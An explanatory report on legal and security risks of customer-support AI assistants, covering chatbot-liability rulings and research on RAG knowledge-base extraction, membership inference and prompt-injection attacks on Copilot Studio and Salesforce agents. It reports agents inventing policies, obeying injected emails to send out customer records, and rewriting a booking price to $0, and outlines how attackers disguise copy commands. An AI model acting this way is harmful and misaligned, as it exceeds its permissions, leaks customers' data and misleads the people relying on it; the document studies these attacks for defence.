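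Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned late applications. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

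Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The often-repeated idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity is Rivers's interpretation of this argument. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

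The correct page did not save the airline either. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check the two against each other. He awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced tickets would have cost with taxes and charges, which he put at $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so the award appears to be $10 too low.)

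Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not submit the relevant part or any evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Another company with a clear contract term might do better. Rivers also did not explain what care would have been enough, so the decision gives little guidance on how thoroughly to test a chatbot.

Courts don't have to follow the decision in other cases, though its reasoning can persuade them. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online body that hears claims of up to $5,000. Moffatt could file the order with the Provincial Court and enforce it like a court order, but that affects only Moffatt and Air Canada. According to the law firm Pushor Mitchell, when the province's courts review the tribunal on legal questions outside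 its special expertise, they generally apply a standard of correctness, so a judge can substitute a different answer.

### Invented, coaxed and outdated terms

An assistant can misstate a company's terms because the model makes something up, because a visitor talks it into a promise, or because the text it works from is wrong. (Outsiders can also plant false text, as in the simulated water-bottle review.)

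In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers who asked about it received an email from "Sam", a support bot, which attributed the logouts to a new login policy that did not exist. Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised on Reddit.

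The likely cause was a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of separate operations. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports Truell's early finding that it arose on slow connections and created unwanted sessions. The company refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies. It had not yet diagnosed the fault when customers asked about it, so its documents probably contained no correct answer for the bot to find.

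Visitors deliberately steered the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. In December 2023, according to one account in the AI Incident Database, a visitor saw that the chatbot ran on ChatGPT and got it to write a computer program. His screenshots spread, and others joined in. Another account in the database says Chris Bakke told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. It then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1.

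The chatbot's vendor, Fullpath, played this down. Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counted 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things and claimed that 99% failed, which would still mean about 30 worked. Nobody outside the company has checked those figures. The dealership soon dropped the chatbot, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*.

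Air Canada's chatbot may have given Moffatt stored text that was outdated or written incorrectly, though people often cite the case as another example of a language model inventing an answer, as does a security executive quoted by Goldman. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The employee's remark that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot fits the stored-text explanation but doesn't prove it. If so, an accurate language model working from the same text would have given Moffatt the same wrong answer.

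### Why retrieval doesn't prevent these errors

Retrieval makes invented terms less common, because the model can take the answer from a passage in its prompt and needs to rely less on what it learned in training. But the search returns the closest chunks even if none of them answers the question. A question about unexplained logouts might return help pages on passwords and sessions, and the model may combine them into a plausible explanation.

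Searching by meaning also doesn't distinguish current policies from outdated ones. If a shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, the old and new policies will have nearly identical embeddings, and the search may well return the old one. Cutting documents into chunks can separate a rule from its exception. The model might then receive a 90-day deadline without the next paragraph, which excludes trips already taken.

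The model can get the answer wrong even when the source text is correct. This seems to have happened at Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. In April 2025 its chatbot confirmed to a user that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither has completed specialist training. When asked next which specialist title they held, the chatbot gave one that doesn't exist.

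The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment. According to Aesthetify, the chatbot drew only on the company's own material, such as its web pages and FAQs. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false claim about the directors' qualifications. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the practice as specialists in plastic surgery. The search may have returned that passage and the model may have applied the title to the directors, but this is a guess. Aesthetify argued that nobody could establish the cause.

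Even a low error rate produces many false statements at the scale of a support desk. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions about terms in a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong will mislead 50 customers with no attacker involved.

### Rulings and regulators since 2025

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026. The company had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision was behind its answers. The court replied that the company had chosen to put the chatbot on its site and had enough control over it. As evidence of that control, the court noted that Aesthetify had easily corrected the error after the complaint by adding an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The court also relied on a 2021 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had treated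 the output of an automatic contract generator as the conduct of the company behind it.

Aesthetify also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' accurate profiles on the website, but the court upheld the claim in full and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

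The German claim was easier to prove than Moffatt's because German unfair competition law requires only a misleading statement that could lead a consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The association therefore did not need to find a patient who had lost money.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) sees a possible trend in the two decisions towards holding companies, in effect, strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, however careful the companies were. Strict liability would go further than *Moffatt*, in which Rivers found a lack of reasonable care. DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States. California has passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

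Regulators broadly agree with the two decisions. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Businesses must make sure answers about prices, products and rights are accurate, and a breach of consumer law can cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law it explains is. The Dutch privacy and consumer regulators said in October 2025 that companies must ensure their chatbots don't give incorrect, evasive or misleading information, and should always offer customers contact with a human, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025).

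### When a promise probably doesn't bind

Bakke's $1 Tahoe differs from Moffatt's fare because Bakke dictated the promise himself. A contract generally requires an offer that a reasonable person in the customer's position would take seriously, and common-law courts generally don't let a buyer enforce a price the buyer knows is a mistake. Someone who has just ordered a chatbot to agree with everything can't reasonably believe that the dealership wants to sell a new SUV for a dollar. A claim for negligent misrepresentation would fail too, because it requires reasonable reliance. The AI Incident Database account also describes the deal as not binding, but that is the writer's opinion, not a ruling.

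In China, a user of a general-purpose chatbot challenged its false information about a university campus. The chatbot insisted that the information was right, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) gives the court's reasons: an AI system cannot make a legally binding declaration of its own, the provider had not used the chatbot to convey one, and the user could not reasonably rely on the promise.

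This gives a shop only limited reassurance. The Chinese provider's service answered questions on any subject and displayed conspicuous warnings that its answers might be wrong. A shop's assistant exists to explain that shop's own terms, so customers have much better reason to rely on it. A shop that has also authorised its assistant to approve refunds will struggle to argue that an approval did not express the shop's intention.

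Cases are difficult when the chatbot's promise is plausible. A customer who haggles politely and gets 15% off has no obvious reason to suspect a mistake, because human sales staff give such discounts too. If the customer got the discount by trickery, the company needs a record to prove it. Plugins whose dashboards leave out forged messages would not provide that record.

### Keeping terms correct

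Each price, deadline and right needs one authoritative version, with a named person responsible for it and an effective date. Other pages and stored chatbot answers should take their wording from that version. When the term changes, the company has to remove the old text from the search index as well as the website. These steps would prevent a contradiction like the one between Air Canada's chatbot and its bereavement page.

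When a customer asks about prices or rights, the assistant should quote the authoritative terms and link to them. A dependable method is for the model to choose a clause by its identifier and for ordinary software to insert the stored wording. The model then can't alter a deadline, though it can still choose the wrong clause, or contradict the quotation if the software lets it add its own text. A link without the quotation gives little protection, as Air Canada found. If no clause answers the question, the assistant should say so and pass the conversation to an employee. Under that rule, Cursor's customers would have waited longer for a reply but would not have received an invented policy.

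The assistant should also have no authority to grant exceptions. Staff, or software that applies fixed rules, should decide discounts and waivers, and the checkout should take its prices from the product database whatever the chat contains. Refund tools need their own limits. A notice in the chat window that the assistant cannot change prices or terms makes it harder for a customer to claim that they reasonably relied on a special deal. The notice probably helps much less when the assistant misstates the ordinary terms, because customers use the assistant to find out what those terms are.

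A filter like Aesthetify's is useful for a known mistake, but if it suppresses the word for a specialist, it may also stop the chatbot from truthfully telling a patient that another doctor at the practice is one. A company can find more errors by testing the chatbot on questions with known answers, including leading questions like the one about the doctors' title, whenever the documents, the system prompt or the model changes. The CMA also expects companies to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review real conversations and complaints, and to correct problems quickly. After finding a wrong answer, the company can search its records for other customers who received it. Air Canada acknowledged its chatbot's error almost three months after Moffatt's conversation, and others may have read the same reply in the meantime.

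## Copying a private knowledge base by asking questions

Even when every answer is correct, a visitor can gradually rebuild the knowledge base by saving the answers and asking next about subjects the earlier ones missed. This works because each answer reveals something of the few chunks of text it was based on. This kind of knowledge extraction matters mainly to companies that have loaded internal documents as well as their published help pages, since a copy of the published pages is worth little.

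### Copying the words or the meaning

Attacks that copy stored text word for word rely on direct prompt injection. Each message combines some text on a subject, which steers the search, with a command to the model to repeat the passages it received. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, compared six extraction attacks, allowing each one 200 messages. They found that a simple product predicts the result well:

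amount leaked ≈ share of messages that make the model repeat passages × share of retrieved chunks that are new

Leakage is measured as a percentage of the most an attacker could get, which is 200 times the number of chunks per search. One attack steered the search with random web text. On emails from the energy company Enron, 83–87% of the chunks it retrieved were new, whichever model answered. The attack got 72.3% of the maximum from Gemini 3 Flash, which repeated passages in response to 88.5% of the messages, but only 0.5% from Qwen-3-235B, which repeated passages in response to 0.5% of them.

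The earliest attacks chose subjects to ask about from random web text, according to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems. Later attacks base their questions on text they have already copied. One, RAG-Thief, has a language model continue a stolen passage, since the continuation will probably resemble a neighbouring chunk. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated the whole process with an open-source model.

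*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called IKEA that uses ordinary-looking questions instead of a command to repeat text, because such a command is easy to spot. The attack starts with questions about keywords that the knowledge base probably covers, then favours keywords close to those that drew informative answers. At the furniture retailer, the questions might move from torn seams to repair costs to who can approve a free repair. The assistant answers in its own words, so the attacker gets the content of the documents without the wording, which is enough for a competitor who wants to know when the retailer waives a fee.

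Membership inference, which only tests whether a particular document is in the knowledge base, can take a handful of questions instead of hundreds.

### How many questions copying takes

Suppose a knowledge base has 1,000 chunks and each answer reveals 5 of them, drawn at random. One question misses any given chunk with probability 1 − 5/1000 = 0.995, and q questions all miss it with probability 0.995^q. The expected share of the knowledge base that the attacker has seen after q questions is therefore

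1 − (1 − 5/1000)^q

An attacker needs about 139 questions to copy half the knowledge base and about 460 to copy 90%. Progress slows because the answers increasingly repeat chunks the attacker already has. The first question reveals five new chunks, but once the attacker has 90%, finding one more takes two questions on average. If no chunk ever came up twice, 200 questions would be enough to copy the whole knowledge base.

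The number of questions needed is proportional to the size of the knowledge base and inversely proportional to the number of chunks per answer. Copying half of a knowledge base of 100,000 chunks would take about 13,900 questions, and copying 90% would take about 46,100.

A real search returns the chunks closest to the question rather than a random sample, so some chunks come up more often than others. A general page about returns comes up whenever someone has a problem with an order, but a note about one discontinued sofa comes up only if someone asks about that sofa. Careless questioning produces even more repeats. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the chunks retrieved by an attack were new. The share was only 11.7% when a language model wrote random sentences from the same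 instruction each time, because the sentences resembled one another. Strings of random words raised it to 20.3%.

Attackers can compensate by computing embeddings of the passages they have copied and writing the next question so that its embedding is far from all of them. Qi and colleagues found that most attacks overlook a second source of overlap: a new question can be far from the copied passages but close to earlier questions. When they made each attack also keep new questions far from its earlier ones, all six attacks improved. IKEA's share of new chunks rose from 24.5% to 35.5%.

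### SNAPRAG against five test systems

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that adapts in this way without using a language model to write its questions. The attack stores each passage it copies, unless the passage nearly duplicates one already stored. It then changes words in the passage step by step until the embedding has moved a chosen distance away, and produces up to six variants at different distances. It sends the most distant variants first because they are the most likely to reach unexplored parts of the knowledge base. The attacker computes embeddings with their own model and doesn't need to know which one the target uses.

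The researchers ran five RAG systems on their own machines, each with 1,000 passages from a public dataset. In the table, the "random draw" column shows the result of the formula above for each system's number of passages per question. The last two columns show how much of the knowledge base the attack recovered within the message budget, first with no defence and then with a moderation model checking every prompt and answer.

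| Knowledge base | Passages per question | Message budget | Half, random draw | Half, measured | Recovered, no defence | Recovered, with moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical texts | 3 | 2,000 | 231 | 997 | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 2,000 | 139 | 942 | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Mixed web topics | 5 | 2,000 | 139 | 453 | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Covid research | 10 | 1,000 | 69 | 219 | 92.1% | 91.8% |
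| Scientific papers | 10 | 1,000 | 69 | 208 | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The real attack needed three to seven times as many questions as the random draw. Overlap accounts for most of the gap, at least on the mixed web topics. When the researchers gave the attack every retrieved passage directly, which ruled out losses from refusals and copying errors, it still needed 412 questions to obtain half the knowledge base, compared with 453 in the ordinary test.

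A passage counted as recovered if its ROUGE-L score against the stolen version exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L measures word overlap using the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Some passages counted as recovered could have had gaps. The two systems that leaked the most also retrieved the most passages per question, which would be expected to increase leakage. But they also used a larger model than the others, so the number of passages may not be the whole explanation.

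The moderation model, Llama Guard 3, sorts text into 14 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and hate, none of which covers copying a knowledge base. It blocked 40.8% of the attack's messages to the Wikipedia system and labelled about half of those as hate, probably because the retrieved articles dealt with wars and ethnic groups. It blocked 1.2% of the messages to the system built on scientific papers. The experiment shows that a company can't rely on general-purpose moderation to stop copying, but it doesn't show whether a filter that looks for commands to repeat text would stop SNAPRAG, which attaches the same command of this kind to every message.

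Coşğun and colleagues say that needing few questions saves the attacker money, because the attacker may have to pay for each one. On a public support assistant, the company pays instead. From the number of tokens the attack used, they estimate that copying half of one of these knowledge bases would cost between $6.69 and $12.07 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, though they did not test the attack on that model.

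### Which defences worked and what they cost

Qi and colleagues tested six attacks against four defences. The knowledge bases held patients' questions to doctors, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries, and the models answering included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

A similarity threshold gave the strongest protection. It makes the search discard chunks that are too far from the question, even if they are the closest available. Attacks that use unnatural text to explore the knowledge base depend on such distant matches. At a threshold of 0.3, these attacks retrieved much less, while IKEA and an attack based on continuations of stolen passages retrieved only slightly less. At 0.5 and above, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing.

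The same setting discards chunks that genuine customers need. Recall, the share of relevant chunks that a search finds, fell sharply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. Customers rarely use the manual's vocabulary, so an assistant with a strict threshold would often find nothing for a badly worded question. It would then have to pass the customer to an employee or, worse, answer without a source.

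A second defence, the query block, has a language model read each message before the search and reject any that seem intended to extract documents. It rejected most of the attacks but let IKEA through. In *LeakDojo*, however, a similar detector cut IKEA's yield from 13.6% of the maximum to 0.3%. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues add a copying command to the question in every attack, which the detector can catch, whereas Qi and colleagues left IKEA's questions plain.

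An attacker can also disguise the command. Zhang and colleagues presented it as part of a reasoning task, and the best disguised attack still got 59.6% of the maximum with the detector on. Adding a check that blocked answers closely matching the retrieved text reduced this to at most 30%.

The other two defences in the benchmark changed the model's instructions. Instructing it not to disclose raw or private text reduced copying for most attacks. Instructing it to summarise the passages and include only what the answer needed reduced copying for every attack, and also worked in other languages. On a Vietnamese medical dataset, summarising cut one attack's word-overlap score from 100 to about 4.

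In *LeakDojo*, a separate model condensed the retrieved chunks before they reached the main model. This reduced leakage considerably, but the answers also stuck less closely to the source. That matters for questions about terms, because a summary might keep a 90-day deadline and lose the exception to it. A company that wants exact quotations from its terms shouldn't have a model condense them first. It can exempt published terms from the defence, since nobody gains anything by copying them.

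Qi and colleagues also tried rewriting the whole knowledge base in advance so that attackers couldn't copy the original wording. This worked better than either change to the instructions. Rewriting about 1,300 Pokémon entries cost $1.60, but they estimated that the 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days to process. The rewritten documents keep the meaning of the originals, so an attacker can still collect a company's internal rules.

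Apart from recall, the benchmark measures only what attackers obtain, not how many genuine customers a query block would turn away.

### Whether real assistants are harder to copy

None of these results comes from a company's live assistant. Coşğun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both say they deliberately avoided attacking real systems. There are reasons to think a deployed assistant's knowledge base would take longer to copy, but some are weaker than others.

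A small shop's knowledge base may well have about 1,000 chunks, but a large company's can have hundreds of thousands. If the ratio of three to seven that SNAPRAG showed also held for 100,000 chunks, copying half would take roughly 40,000 to 100,000 questions. Few attackers would want half of everything, though, and Xu and colleagues also list attacks that target selected records. The retailer's rules for waiving fees might fill 30 chunks, and a competitor can ask about fees directly, so the other 99,970 chunks offer little protection.

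The models in the SNAPRAG tests were also small, with 8 billion parameters at most, but *LeakDojo* suggests that leading commercial models don't resist better. Across the models it tested, those that were better at following instructions tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58). The attack from *Pirates of the RAG* got 88.3% of the maximum from Gemini 3 Flash on the Enron emails and 83.2% from GPT-5.1. Those models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be better at refusing.

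Some features of deployed systems help the attacker. For example, many assistants have a model rephrase a customer's question before the search, to make up for poor wording. Zhang and colleagues found that rephrasing also let badly written attack questions reach more of the knowledge base.

A better reason to think real assistants are harder to copy is that they normally answer in their own words. Coşğun and colleagues tested this with RAGCrawler, an attack that asks natural questions and keeps a map of the information it has collected. With 1,000 questions, it recovered at most 1% of the passages word for word, but the passages behind its useful answers made up 38% to 84% of each knowledge base. Those percentages count every passage the search returned for those answers, three to ten for each, though an answer may use only one or two. The attacker therefore learned less than the percentages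 suggest, but it is unclear how much less, because counting passages doesn't show which facts the answers revealed.

Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) support the general objection in *ALDEN*, writing that existing extraction attacks typically recover little and have limited practical effect. However, they were introducing a more effective attack of their own, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier ones.

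### Message limits and accounts

Few customers need to send a support assistant more than 20 messages a day, so a daily limit of 20 would inconvenience almost nobody. The table shows how long copying the knowledge base would take under that limit. The fifty visitors could be one person running a script in fifty sessions.

| Goal | Questions | One visitor | Fifty visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 1,000 chunks, random draw | 139 | 7 days | Same day, 3 messages each |
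| 90% of 1,000 chunks, random draw | 460 | 23 days | Same day, 10 messages each |
| Half of 1,000 passages, SNAPRAG's easiest target | 208 | 11 days | Same day, 5 messages each |
| Half of 1,000 passages, SNAPRAG's hardest target | 997 | 50 days | Same day, 20 messages each |
| Half of 100,000 chunks, random draw | about 13,900 | almost 2 years | 14 days |
| 90% of 100,000 chunks, random draw | about 46,100 | more than 6 years | 47 days |

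With the limit, a visitor using one session needs weeks instead of an afternoon to copy the knowledge base, and the company may change its documents or notice the pattern in that time. But an anonymous visitor can easily open fifty sessions, and the limit then does almost nothing to protect a small knowledge base.

Limits designed to stop floods of messages don't help either. SNAPRAG took so long to compute each question that it sent one message every 95 to 439 seconds on average, so a limit of one message a minute wouldn't have slowed it. It copied half of each knowledge base in about a day.

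Total traffic is harder to hide. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month gets about 330 a day, and fifty extra visitors sending 20 messages each in a day would quadruple that. Zhang and colleagues kept their attacks to 200 messages partly because more might alert an operator. An attacker could still spread the messages over a few months.

The company could also count how many different internal chunks each visitor's questions retrieve. A customer with a torn sofa might ask ten questions and keep retrieving the same few chunks, while an extraction attack is designed to reach new ones every time. A limit on new chunks would affect an attacker much more than a customer. None of these experiments tested such a limit, and an attacker could get around it too by using many sessions.

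Any per-visitor limit depends on how hard it is to become a new visitor. Requiring an account that needs only an email address adds little protection, because a script can create addresses in bulk. Tying the account to a paid order or a verified phone number makes fifty identities expensive and gives the company someone to block, but it also shuts out people with questions before they buy, as people often have. The company can answer those questions without a login if anonymous visitors' searches cover only published pages.

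### Checking whether one document is there

Message limits don't stop membership inference, which tests whether a particular document is in the knowledge base, because it needs so few questions. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack called MEntA, which starts from a document the attacker already has. The attacker asks the assistant a varied set of natural questions that the document answers. Software splits the replies into single claims, and a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another compares each claim with the document. If the document is in the knowledge base, the search will probably find it and the replies will match its details. If it isn't, the assistant will tend to refuse or make something up. The attacker combines the results into a score and concludes that the document is present if the score passes a threshold.

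The assistant doesn't have to repeat any text for this to work, as *E-MIA* (2026) also points out. Some older methods need more than a chat window offers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks that use the model's confidence scores, which a support assistant doesn't normally show. *DCMI* (2025) begins with an attacker who has about 1,000 samples from the knowledge base, then drops that assumption, and finally considers one who sees only the answers, as an anonymous visitor would.

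A competitor could use such a test on a leaked draft of next year's price list. If the assistant's answers match the draft's unusual figures, the draft is probably in the company's knowledge base and probably genuine. The test is less reliable for facts that appear elsewhere, because the assistant may have got them from a published page or from the model's training data.

At five questions per document, a visitor limited to 20 messages a day can still check four documents daily. A query block is unlikely to stop ordinary questions, and summarising doesn't help as long as the summary is accurate. The company can stop the test from working only by keeping the document out of that visitor's searches.

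## A customer service agent that emailed out customer records

Copying a knowledge base through a chat window takes many questions because each answer draws on only a few chunks. An assistant that can also query a database and send email can give away far more in one message. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, demonstrated this in early 2025. It used a copy of a customer service agent (a support assistant that calls tools without waiting for a human) that the consulting firm McKinsey had built. The copy held sample data, and Zenity did not attack McKinsey's own system.

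### McKinsey's agent and Zenity's copy

McKinsey made its agent with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents without programming, and Microsoft presented it in a video in October 2024. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) explains that the agent monitored an inbox for customer requests. It looked up the customer's earlier dealings with the firm, chose the right consultant and emailed that consultant the details.

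Sharbat and his colleagues at Zenity built a simpler version with the same parts. Any email to the inbox started the agent. It could read a file that listed which employee looked after each customer account. One tool fetched records from a Salesforce customer database, and another sent email. The database was a sandbox, a separate environment for testing, according to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025).

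The experiment shows what happens to an agent with this design when nobody adds other checks. Sharbat sometimes writes as if he had attacked McKinsey's original agent, but his description of it rests on Microsoft's video, so we can't tell from the experiment what other checks McKinsey had in place.

### Four emails

The attacker starts with only the inbox's address. The researchers first sent an email disguised as a correction to the agent's instructions. In it, they asked for the names of the agent's knowledge sources and gave an outside address for the reply. The agent sent back the name of the contact file. After a nearly identical email, it also sent the names and descriptions of its tools, including the ones for fetching Salesforce records and sending email.

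Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the next two emails, which used these names. One asked for the contents of the contact file, and seconds later the agent sent all of it, about 10 rows. The other told the agent to fetch customer records with the Salesforce tool and email them to the attacker. The reply contained dozens of complete records, as many as fit in one email. No employee clicked on or approved anything.

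Zenity overstates its demonstration by calling it the theft of a company's entire customer database. To get the rest of a large database, an attacker would have to keep emailing the agent to ask for the next batch. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time, so 1,000 rows would take about ten emails, compared with the hundreds of questions needed to copy most of 1,000 chunks through a chat window. An attacker who can specify which rows to send doesn't waste requests on rows already copied. Zenity didn't try this on a large database, where limits on the tools might have slowed the attack.

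### Removing one permission at a time

The attack relied on three permissions. The agent reacted to email from anyone, its service identity could read every customer's records, and the model could send email to any address it chose.

Zenity advises companies to list the exact addresses that can trigger an agent. A customer service inbox has to accept mail from customers, so the list would include all of their addresses. A stranger would then have to forge a customer's address, as De Ceukelaire did with support chatbots. Mail servers can reject many forgeries by checking whether a message came from the domain it names. But a dishonest customer, or anyone who had broken into a customer's mailbox, could still get everything the researchers got, including other customers' records.

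Suppose instead that the trigger stays open but ordinary software limits each lookup to the sender's own account. A stranger would get no customer records, and a customer would get only their own. Someone who forged a customer's address would get that customer's records. The contact file would still leak, because the agent can search all of it no matter who writes in. The file lists accounts and the employees responsible for them, which is useful to a competitor or to a fraudster posing as an account manager. The company could replace the file with a lookup that returns only the sender's row.

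The third option is to restrict whom the agent can email. This agent's job was to forward requests to colleagues, so it never needed to write to an outside address. If the email tool had accepted only staff addresses, the attacker would have received no reply to any of the four emails and wouldn't even have learned the names of the tools. The attacker could still have made the agent send employees a malicious link from a trusted internal address, or send one customer's records to an employee with no reason to see them.

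Restricting recipients also fails if the agent can change the addresses on file. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reports another Zenity demonstration, against Salesforce's Einstein assistant. A planted support ticket made the assistant replace the customer's email address on every ticket, so that the company's messages to customers would pass through a server the attacker controlled. Salesforce said it fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025.

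For an agent that only forwards mail, restricting recipients is probably the best of the three changes, because it blocks the theft and has no downside for the company. A public support assistant can't rely on it, because it has to accept text from strangers and answer them, so an attacker can read stolen records in the reply. The company can only limit what the assistant reads on behalf of the person it is answering.

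Many later attacks use the same combination of untrusted input, broad reading and free sending. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls it the "lethal trifecta".

### Microsoft's fix and Zenity's interest in the result

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Four days later it paid Zenity an $8,000 reward and rated the flaw as a critical information disclosure vulnerability.

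Microsoft didn't explain the fix. The researchers' emails stopped working, and Zenity inferred from its tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a model that tries to recognise and block injected instructions. If so, the fix removed none of the three permissions. Zenity warns that attackers can reword their emails to get past a classifier, but its report doesn't include a reworded email that succeeded.

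Zenity has a commercial interest in this warning. It uses the same demonstration to advertise its protection for Copilot Studio agents, and an investor mentions the research in Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million*. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an independent Microsoft specialist admits to being instinctively suspicious of reports like this one, but takes the finding seriously because Microsoft did. Microsoft's confirmation and payment are good evidence that the attack worked as described, since the company had no reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

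Mitchell quotes Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, as saying that this kind of hijacking isn't a vulnerability anyone can fix. That claim helps Zenity sell monitoring software, but David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, which sells no such product, reached much the same conclusion.

### Over 3,000 agents on the internet

SecurityWeek also reports that researchers found over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet. Mitchell puts the number at over 3,500 and writes that all of them remain vulnerable to similar attacks.

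The count shows that outsiders can reach agents other than Zenity's replica, but not that an attack would have worked on any of them. Neither article explains how the researchers counted the agents, how many could read private records or how many could send email. An agent that answers questions about opening hours from public pages would count the same as one connected to a customer database. Some of the agents may not have been working, like many of the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues tried.

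The number could also be too low because a search of the web could miss agents like McKinsey's, which are started by email and need no web page.

### A travel agent that changed its own price

Tenable, another security company, built and tested a Copilot Studio agent that customers talk to directly. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes this travel-booking agent, which could create, look up and change bookings. The researchers filled it with invented names and card details and gave it restrictive instructions.

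The agent refused a plain request to list its tools. Tenable's researchers then presented the request as part of the agent's own instructions, a variant of a known attack, and got the full list. Zenity had used a similar trick in the emails that Microsoft's fix later stopped. Tenable published its results in December 2025, more than seven months after that fix, so they somewhat support Zenity's warning about rewording. The support is limited because Tenable typed its requests into a chat, and Microsoft may have fixed only agents triggered by incoming messages.

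The researchers read other customers' bookings without any injection. They asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned the card details for all three. They had given it a tool called "get item" rather than "get items", expecting it to return one reservation at a time. The tool did so, but the agent called it three times and combined the results. Even with a limit of one call per message, a visitor could have read other customers' bookings by sending more messages.

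Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* describes the attack as bypassing identity checks. If the agent's instructions contained such a check, the lookup tool didn't enforce it. The tool needed to check who the visitor was and return only that visitor's reservations.

The researchers also used an injected instruction to make the agent lower the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Customers could use the agent to change their travel dates or the number of guests, and the tool for these changes could also write to the price field. The agent altered the booking record itself, whereas the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot had only promised a car for $1. A real company that charged customers from that record would have lost the money unless someone noticed.

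Tenable recommends limiting write access to the fields an agent needs. In this case, the update tool should accept only dates and guest numbers, and ordinary software should calculate the price. Tenable also sells a product for securing AI systems, but following this advice doesn't require it.

The price change needed neither private data nor a way to send anything out. The lethal trifecta describes data theft, so a company that checks its agents only for the trifecta would miss the price change, and it needs to review permission to change records separately.

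### Instructions planted in public forms

Attackers can also reach an agent through a web form. Many companies have a form where potential customers, known as leads, enter their contact details and a comment. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts these entries into the customer database, and employees can then ask Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents, to process them.

In September 2025, the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw in this arrangement called ForcedLeak. An attacker put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent also followed the attacker's instructions. It collected details of other leads and added them to the address of an image. Loading the image sent the details to the server at that address (The Hacker News, 2025).

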